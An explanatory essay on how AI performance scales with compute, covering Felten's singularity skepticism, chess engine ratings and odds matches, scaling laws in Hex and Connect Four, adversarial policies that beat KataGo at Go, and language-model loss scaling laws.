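Felten began by pointing out that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold, without changing the nature of human existence. People value computing for what it does for them, and he thought turning it into benefits like better health brought sharply diminishing returns.

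Chess was his example from AI. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, even though hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvements in the designer will bring only linear improvements in its designs.

Felten modeled the growth rate of intelligence as proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows roughly as T·log(T), where T is time. This is barely faster than linear growth. When T doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, intelligence increases by a factor of about 2.2. Felten accepted that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he found it plausible and thought the burden of proof lay with people who predict an intelligence explosion.

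Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten called their alternative "ExpElo", the exponential of an Elo rating. ExpElo is another name for Bradley–Terry strength, so it yields the same predictions as Elo, but a linear rise in Elo becomes an exponential rise in ExpElo.

Felten agreed with all of that, and added that anyone can turn any steadily rising line into an exponential in the same way. He thought the question was which scale is the more natural measure of skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation's classes each span the same number of Elo points.

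A better reason to prefer Elo than its convenience for sorting people is that gains add up. Suppose a player gains 50 Elo points from solving puzzles and then 50 from studying openings. The two gains are equal in Elo, but in ExpElo the second is a third larger because it came later.

One reader, Sami Liedes, rejected both scales. He wrote that we can only rank players by ability, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary and the growth rate of those numbers is not evidence of anything. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong. Another reader replied that such measures have a limit, and that progress appears to slow near it because only the hard cases remain.

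Liedes goes too far about the numbers, because game results show more than the order in which players rank. A player who scores 53% against a rival and one who scores 99% both rank above that rival, but their scores reflect a real difference in how they play. He is right about growth rates, however, because the results don't determine whether to plot the odds or their logarithm.

The choice of measure can reverse Felten's conclusion. If intelligence grows as T·log(T), its exponential grows as T to the power T, which is faster than any ordinary exponential. The same machines over the same period can therefore be described as showing stagnation or an explosion.

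Part of Felten's argument holds even on his critics' scale, ExpElo, because playing strength still grew much more slowly than computing power. A gain of 50 Elo a year multiplies ExpElo by 1.33 a year, while Felten's figure for computing power is 1.6. Over 30 years, playing strength grows about 5,600-fold and computing power more than a million-fold, and some of the gain in strength came from better algorithms rather than hardware. Returns to compute diminished on both scales, but they were "merely linear" only in Elo.

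### The "Rating of God"

Felten expected both curves to level off soon anyway, as programs neared perfect play. He imagined a player, Alice, who chooses a non-optimal move 1% of the time. If each side makes 50 moves per game, she makes about one error every two games. In the error-free half of her games, she scores evenly against a perfect opponent, whom Felten calls God, and at worst she loses all the others. She therefore scores at least 25%, so God's rating is at most about 200 points above hers.

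(He was simplifying. If Alice's errors are independent, about 60% of her games contain none, and the limit is nearer 145 points.)

Felten used an estimate from Regan's research that put the "Rating of God", the rating of a perfect player, at about 3600. With Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, he expected ratings to level off within a few years.

Engine ratings on current lists are well above 3600. CCRL (2026), a rating list run by hobbyists, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4103 on CCRL's separate list for Fischer Random, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Neither rating alone refutes the estimate, because each list has its own zero point.

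The gaps between versions are safer evidence. By Felten's figures, perfect play is only 200 points above the Stockfish of early 2018, when version 8 was the latest release. Version 11 was about 150 points stronger than version 8. Version 14 was roughly 200 points stronger than version 11, according to approximate ratings from hobbyist tests in 2021, and version 17 leads version 14 by 72 points at equal times on balanced openings. The gaps total about 420 points. Adding up leads between successive versions can be misleading, but the total would have to be more than twice the true gap for 3600 to be the ceiling.

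The likely flaw is in how researchers count errors. If they use another engine to identify mistakes, it will miss any that it would have made itself. Regan says his move ratings actually measure similarity to the engine Rybka 3 and probably stop distinguishing between players somewhere below a rating of 3100. A correspondence chess master among Felten's readers suggested using endgame tables instead, which contain perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. These would catch every real error, but only in endgames.

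Felten's forecast of a slowdown has held up better than his ceiling. Stockfish 14 led the CCRL blitz list in 2021 with a rating of 3745, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The May 2026 leader was 47 points higher, about as much as engines used to gain in a year. The growing share of draws accounts for some of the slowdown. A perfect player would never lose from a sound starting position, but the best engines can still be beaten. In *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), a January 2026 version of Stockfish scored 64% over 27,000 games against other strong engines and lost 1,358 of them.

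Human players are far behind chess engines. The world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2710 going into his 2026 title defence, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). Taken at face value, the gap of nearly 1,100 points means he would score about one point in 500 games against an engine. This is only a rough estimate because human and engine ratings come from separate pools, and an ordinary match would do little to improve it.

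### Giving away a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicapping the engine makes the contest close enough to measure again. At "knight odds", the engine starts without one of its knights. Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts their values at the start of a game closer to 3, 4 and 8.

| Date | Handicap | Human side | Time for each human player | Score, engine first |
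|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | knight | David Navara | mostly blitz | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | knight | Awonder Liang | rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| By mid-2025 | knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
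| March 2026 | queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Leela played all of these matches. Before then, grandmasters usually won at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four knight-odds matches against versions of the engine Komodo between 2020 and 2022, and the humans won all of them.

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Leela scored much better against Liang. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the main change was the neural network. Navara faced a standard one, while Liang faced one that the developers had trained specially for odds games. The two scores imply an improvement of roughly 280 Elo, though this estimate is based on only 24 games.

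Odds play calls for a different kind of skill. Sadler, an English grandmaster, observes that keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the bots, explains that they avoid even exchanges because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

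Humans do much better against engines when they have more time to think. Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, won a slow match at knight odds, while Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, had no chance in a fast one. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes how Benjamin won his first two games by closing the position with symmetrical pawns, then played safely to protect his lead.

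At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. In the slow games in Jerusalem it performed at 2321, while still moving at blitz speed. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference of about 600 Elo to the humans' extra thinking time. They had roughly 25 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth around 130 Elo to them. This estimate is rough because the two groups of players were very different, and many in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

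The latest challenge had a larger handicap: Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers added one second per move to the time limit. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

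In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves very little because it is too easy to make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. The project estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds and one rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, so a strong grandmaster should win at rook odds.

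Graham Laight, another member of the forum, argued in the same thread that an engine starting so far behind can't win or even draw unless the human blunders. A perfect opponent with an extra knight would presumably win every game, however strong the engine became. But even masters find it hard to play almost perfectly. In Jerusalem, nobody with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

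## Trained game players: Hex, Connect Four and Go

Most of the chess experiments varied inference compute, which the program uses to search for each move. Training compute also makes a program stronger, and researchers have measured its effect most cleanly in board games small enough for a computer to play perfectly.

The programs in these studies learn using AlphaZero's method. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are guesswork. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, using the network to choose which lines to explore, so the move it chooses is usually better than the network's first choice. The program plays many games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates towards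 the actual results. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats without any human games.

### Hex on seven sizes of board

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones (2021) chose the game for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because changing the board size changes its difficulty. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and rated them using the results of about 700 million games.

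Unlike chess ratings, these ratings measure how far a player is from perfect play. Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero and measured every other player against it.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any model reached. On every board, the curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line, and flattens again at zero, the rating of perfect play. Along the straight part, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo. Random and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo apart on the 9×9 board, so going from one to the other takes roughly 10,000 times the compute. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

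The returns to training compute are logarithmic up to the ceiling of perfect play. Below that ceiling, a player with ten times its opponent's training compute is favored to win by about 18 to 1. Once both can play perfectly, the extra compute gains nothing.

Jones could predict the curves for larger boards from those he fitted to smaller ones, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes. He found no sudden jumps in strength that might have marked the discovery of a key idea, though he thought this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

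### Training longer or searching longer

Jones also varied how many positions trained models searched on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512. More training compute and more inference compute both improved play, and one could replace the other. A model with ten times the training compute of another could match its strength with about one fifteenth of the inference compute, down to the minimum search of one position. If ten times the training compute is worth 500 Elo, each doubling of training compute adds about 150 Elo and each doubling of search adds about 128.

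This surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute at inference than in training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Whether to put more compute into training or search depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. At the rate Jones found, 1% more training compute saves about 1.18% of the search compute. Extra training therefore reduces total compute until training uses 1.18 times as much as search does over all the games. At that point, about 54% of the compute goes to training and 46% to search, however many games the program plays. A program that will play a billion games should therefore get far more training than one that will play ten, and search less at each move.

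A larger network takes more compute to run, so it can examine fewer positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four programs equal inference compute, larger networks played better only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, they could examine too few positions. The best size increased with the compute budget.

### The highest number wins

Jones noticed that, while performance is still rising with compute, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out a toy model that gives the same figure. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins.

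Suppose one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, all from the same distribution. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

n / (n + m)

With n = 2m, the chance of winning is 2/3, or a lead of 120 Elo. With ten times the compute, the chance is 10/11 and the lead is 400 Elo. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with strength equal to compute, so the exponent is exactly 1. It holds for any distribution of the numbers, as long as ties are impossible.

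Jones suggests that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. He treats the match as a coincidence until somebody finds the same behaviour in other games.

The match is also only approximate. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds 150 Elo and gives the stronger player a 70% share, close to the toy model's 67%. But the difference compounds, and with 100 times the compute the measured slope gives odds of about 316 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in the toy model.

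If the toy model held generally, playing strength would always be proportional to compute. A player with a tenth of its opponent's compute would win one game in eleven at any scale. Ratings would rise in a straight line as long as computers kept improving at a steady rate. If computing power grew 60% a year, which is Felten's figure, ratings would rise by about 82 Elo a year. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year, even with better algorithms.

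Chess departs from the model in very short searches, where doubling compute gains up to 400 Elo, and in long ones, where it gains fewer than 40. The model has no draws and no perfect play, since a player can always pick a higher number. Adding draws and perfect play makes the returns shrink. Suppose a small fraction of the numbers are "perfect", and two players who each hold a perfect number draw the game. When the player with less compute has a 50% chance of holding one, an opponent with twice the compute leads by 104 Elo. Each time both players double their compute, the lead falls, first to 68 Elo, then to 20 and then to about 1.

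Even this version doesn't fully describe chess. It predicts that the better player's advantage in decisive games will grow as both sides get more compute, but that advantage shrank for Komodo and Fritz. This is probably because positions in a chess search are not independent draws, since both copies of the engine overlook the same things. When compute is low, searching slightly deeper can reveal a capture that the other copy misses entirely, which helps far more than doubling a pool of random numbers.

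### The same curve as a power law

Neumann and Gros used the same training method for Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained each design six times from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. They stated the results as power laws in playing strength, which makes them easy to compare with the Hex results.

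| Game | Exponent for training compute | Elo per doubling | Share of points with twice the compute | Compute multiple that doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 150 | 70% | 1.7 |
| Toy model | 1.00 | 120 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 66 | 59% | 3.5 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 45 | 56% | 6.5 |

The toy model's result falls between those of the measured games. Neumann and Gros don't know why strength rises so much faster in Hex. They suggest that the games may differ in kind, or that Jones's networks may have benefited from being made deeper as well as wider. Oware, a game of capturing seeds from pits, has the least reliable figure because many of the networks needed more training and the largest trained badly.

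Strength also followed a power law in network size when training was plentiful, with exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent predicts how fast the best network size grows with compute, and this prediction fitted the data. With ten times the compute, a developer should use a network a little over four times as large and stop training well before it stops improving. If the same rule held for chess and Go, a network up to 100 times larger could have made better use of AlphaZero's compute, but nobody had shown that the rule held for those games.

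The trend appeared in game results but was much harder to see in the networks' errors. Larger Connect Four networks won many more games, yet they were hardly better at predicting the winner from random positions when checked against a solver's correct answers.

### When a larger network plays worse

In Oware and checkers, ratings stop following the straight line before they reach a ceiling. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the fall did not mean that the networks had run out of room to improve.

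The proposed cause is that captures in Oware and checkers remove pieces from the board, so many different games reach the same few positions near the end. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, and positions become more varied as the game goes on. The late positions in Oware and checkers appear very often in the training data, even though a short search can usually find the right move in them.

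Large Oware networks predicted the results of such endings better than small ones did, but judged openings worse. The largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose during training. Neumann and Gros suspect that learning the endings interferes with learning the openings, because the correct values of endings stay fixed while those of early positions shift as the program's play changes.

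The evidence is clearer for Oware than for checkers. Removing late positions from the training data might not solve the problem. No complete theory yet explains why any of these game players follow power laws, so a straight-line fit over one range of network sizes is weak evidence about sizes nobody has trained.

### Testing whether strength is transitive

A single rating assumes that strength is transitive, meaning free of cycles like those in StarCraft II. To check whether this assumption had distorted his results, Jones rated the Hex players again using only their games against one top player, 64,000 games each. The curves were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of about 600 Elo per tenfold increase instead of about 510. Neumann and Gros ran a similar check with a Connect Four solver that they weakened by varying amounts, and their exponent for network size hardly changed.

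These checks support the trend, but none of them included an opponent trained to beat one particular player rather than to play well in general.

### The novice that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo was then the strongest Go program available to the public, and it learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In Go, players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

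KataGo's search is measured in "visits", each of which usually adds one position to the search tree. Its rating rises with the logarithm of the number of visits, by about 148 Elo per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimated that with only 512 visits a move, KataGo was more than 600 Elo above the top-ranked human, who could therefore expect to win about 2% of games against it.

The attacker trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's internals.

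The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early by passing, under a strict scoring rule for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against passing too soon stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the version with that rule. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

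At 4,096 visits a move, the ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule.

The attacker is a very poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. GnuGo, an older program, ranks higher on that server. Even so, GnuGo is about 2,100 Elo below a version of AlphaZero that Wang and colleagues judged at most slightly superhuman. A player 2,100 Elo below its opponent should score about one point in 180,000 games, yet the attacker almost always beats a program even stronger than that version of AlphaZero.

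KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single rating can capture their relative strength. An early version of KataGo, much weaker than the final one, resisted the ring attack better. An expert who studied its games thought it was saved by a beginner's habit of making unnecessary defensive moves, not by understanding the trap.

### More search against the ring attack

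Extra inference compute helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end home hardware.

Going from 4,096 visits to ten million is about 11 doublings. If the straight line continued that far, they would add some 1,660 Elo against normal opponents, or 148 per doubling, but they added only about 460 against this attacker, or 41 per doubling. The match at ten million visits had only 50 games, so the true gain per doubling against this attacker could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 Elo, which is still clearly far below 148.

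Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

People can also use the trick, and they don't need the thousands of GPU-days it took to find it. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program that other people ran online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The method also worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program.

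### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move.

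Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three more thorough repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the attacker. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They trained new attackers against each resulting program.

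| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

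In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

The repairs still made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of its victim's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the nine-round series did better against deep search but used 26% of the victim's compute. Both shares are small, but the second is more than five times the first.

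Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round series, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. But the defence doesn't carry over to new versions of the attack. A program that has learned to escape one ring can still lose to the next, even though human players find the rings much alike and equally easy to escape.

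The vision transformer also failed, so the old network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself may almost never encounter a ring in danger, so it gets little practice in judging one. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but it would need more compute. The tests cover KataGo networks only up to May 2024.

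### What a rating lead guarantees

A rating lead predicts results against opponents like those who produced the rating, and for normal opponents the prediction is still good. KataGo would still beat almost any professional who had never heard of the ring attack, and extra compute would make it stronger against such players.

The lead gives no such assurance against somebody who can practise on a copy of the program. A rating measures average performance over positions from ordinary games, but an attacker needs only one kind of position that the program misjudges and a reliable way to reach it. The program also can't learn from its losses unless its developers train it again, whereas a human champion who lost to a ring would probably avoid the next one.

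Perfect play in every position would be a guarantee, but matching a perfect opponent doesn't prove that a player has achieved it. Jones's best Hex players matched MoHex over 128 games, but those games tested only the positions that arise against MoHex. A strange, objectively bad move might lead to a position the network had never learned to play.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, their result shows that a program can lead by many hundreds of Elo and have a weakness that a beginner would notice, and that a rival can find that weakness with about a seventh of the leader's training compute.

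## Language-model loss and training compute

Researchers measure a language model's progress by how well it predicts text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 5% gives 3.0, and 0.25% gives 6.0. A model's overall loss is its average loss per token over a large amount of text it did not see in training.

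Loss is therefore a logarithmic score, like an Elo rating, except that lower is better. A drop of one nat multiplies the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token by about 2.7, whether the loss falls from 6 to 5 or from 3 to 2.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Loss followed separate power laws in the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply.

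| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from one doubling | Multiple that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 |
| Compute, with the best model size | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 |

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it must flatten eventually, because text is partly unpredictable. Their formulas also contradict each other at around 10²⁴ operations, where the predicted loss drops below the minimum that the amount of training text would allow. They guessed that loss might level off near 1.7 nats, though they called the numbers highly uncertain.

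Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than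 Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than 7 points higher.

Much of the disagreement came from experimental details. Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs perform worse than they could have, and most of their models were small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) closely reproduces their rule by copying their batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters.

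Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. For example, no model can reliably predict the number that follows "the winning ticket was" without information about the draw. The rest of the loss is called the reducible loss.

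The published numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded its exponents too far. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. It gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla used.

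Developers now often depart from that ratio on purpose. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the slopes of scaling laws vary between experiments, so a scaling law is a local description of data, not a universal theorem.

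### A million times the compute, or ninety

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord calculated that if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), using the 2020 exponent, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. He defined accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. This growth is slower than exponential, but the powers in tractable computer science problems are rarely above 3.

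Ord also observed that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the last. He wrote that people would certainly hope to notice an improvement after putting 70 times the resources into most other activities. He concluded that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

His arithmetic is correct for the law he used, but the figure of a million is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Before correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.057, which would lower the figure to about 190,000. The improvement from halving the loss also depends on the starting loss. Going from 6 nats to 3 multiplies the typical probability of the right token by 20, while going from 3 to 1.5 multiplies it by only 4.5.

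The bigger issue is that the 2020 law has no floor. Hoffmann's formula does, and it gives a very different number for the loss above the floor. When a developer divides compute between size and text in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate, in proportion to C^(−κ), where

κ = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

When κ is 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ), or about 90, times as much compute. The corrected exponents raise κ to 0.178, which lowers the multiple to about 49.

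The table applies Kaplan's law and the corrected fit to the same amounts of compute. The two describe loss on different text, tokenized differently, so their close agreement in the first two rows is partly coincidence.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss, 2020 law | Loss, corrected fit | Reducible part of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 2.93 | 1.11 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.31 | 0.49 |
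| 10²³ | 1.87 | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.48 | 1.91 | 0.09 |

Compute rises a million-fold from top to bottom. Over that range, the 2020 law predicts that loss will halve, as Ord calculated. With a floor, total loss falls by only about a third, but the reducible part falls by more than 90%. Adding the floor therefore makes the returns look worse when measured by total loss, as Ord does, and much better when measured by reducible loss. A developer who starts at a total loss of 2.31 could never halve it, because half of that is 1.15, which is below the floor.

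Over a limited range, the two laws are hard to tell apart. At 10²⁰ operations, the reducible loss is 29% of the total loss, so an exponent of 0.178 for the reducible loss looks like an exponent of 0.051 for the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plots the laws together and finds that their slopes are similar up to about 10²² operations but diverge strongly beyond that and at very small compute budgets.

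Ord noticed that Hoffmann's curve of the best loss for each compute budget bends on a log-log chart, and he took the bend as a sign that scaling was even worse than a power law. A floor below which loss cannot fall would produce a bend like that by itself. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the bend but left explaining it to future work.

Kaplan and colleagues had already given a good reason for subtracting a floor. Adding random tokens to every text in a test would raise every model's loss by the same amount. Halving the loss would then be harder or even impossible, although the models would be no worse. The distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and Kaplan and colleagues thought that even a small decrease in it might mean a significant improvement in quality.

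However, researchers have only inferred the floor of real text, by extending a curve beyond their data. The corrected estimate of 1.82 has a standard error of 0.03, which is about a third of the reducible loss in the last row of the table, so "half of what remains" is rather uncertain for the largest models.

Ninety times the compute is still a large increase for one halving of the reducible loss, and it is close to the increase that Ord found so disappointing. The 70-fold steps between GPT generations fall between 49 and 90, so each step would have roughly halved the reducible loss if the developers had divided compute optimally. Whether that was a good return depends on what people could do with the better model.

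### From loss to correct answers

Fogelson and colleagues offer a simple way to get from loss to test scores, building on earlier work by Schaeffer. If L is the reducible loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). Suppose an answer needs T correct tokens, and the model has the same independent chance at each one. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is

accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

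In the table, each row halves the reducible loss, which takes between 49 and 90 times the compute.

| Reducible loss | Accuracy, 20-token answers | Accuracy, 200-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 2% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 14% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.025 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.0125 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.00625 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.003125 | 94% | 54% |

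On a test with 200-token answers, accuracy would barely improve for most of the table, then rise from under 1% to over 50% in three halvings. On the 20-token test, accuracy starts rising quickly much earlier and is already levelling off by the last row. The loss follows the same power law throughout, and progress looks flat, then fast, then flat again only when measured by test accuracy.

Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-curve that is steepest where accuracy is 37%. Fogelson and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Owen and one by Ruan and colleagues, that found S-shaped relationships between real benchmark scores and the logarithm of compute.

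Even at its steepest, the curve rises by only 13 to 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 30 million times the compute with the corrected exponents, and about 500 million times with Hoffmann's. If the formula is roughly right, extra training compute alone can't explain a benchmark score that rises from 10% to 90% in a year or two. Much of that rise must come from better algorithms, training aimed at the tested skill, or more inference compute.

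Near the top of the curve, the error rate is approximately L × T, so halving the errors means halving the reducible loss. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% requires a tenfold reduction in that loss, which takes 400,000 to 3 million times the compute. The gain is less than one percentage point, but it removes nine in ten failures. Fogelson and colleagues therefore suggest counting the "nines" of reliability, which rise linearly with the logarithm of compute and have no maximum.

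Each token in an answer depends on the tokens before it, and some are much easier to predict than others. Multiplying the token probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier tokens into account, but using one average loss for every token and every question is a mistake. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, and a few determine whether it is correct.

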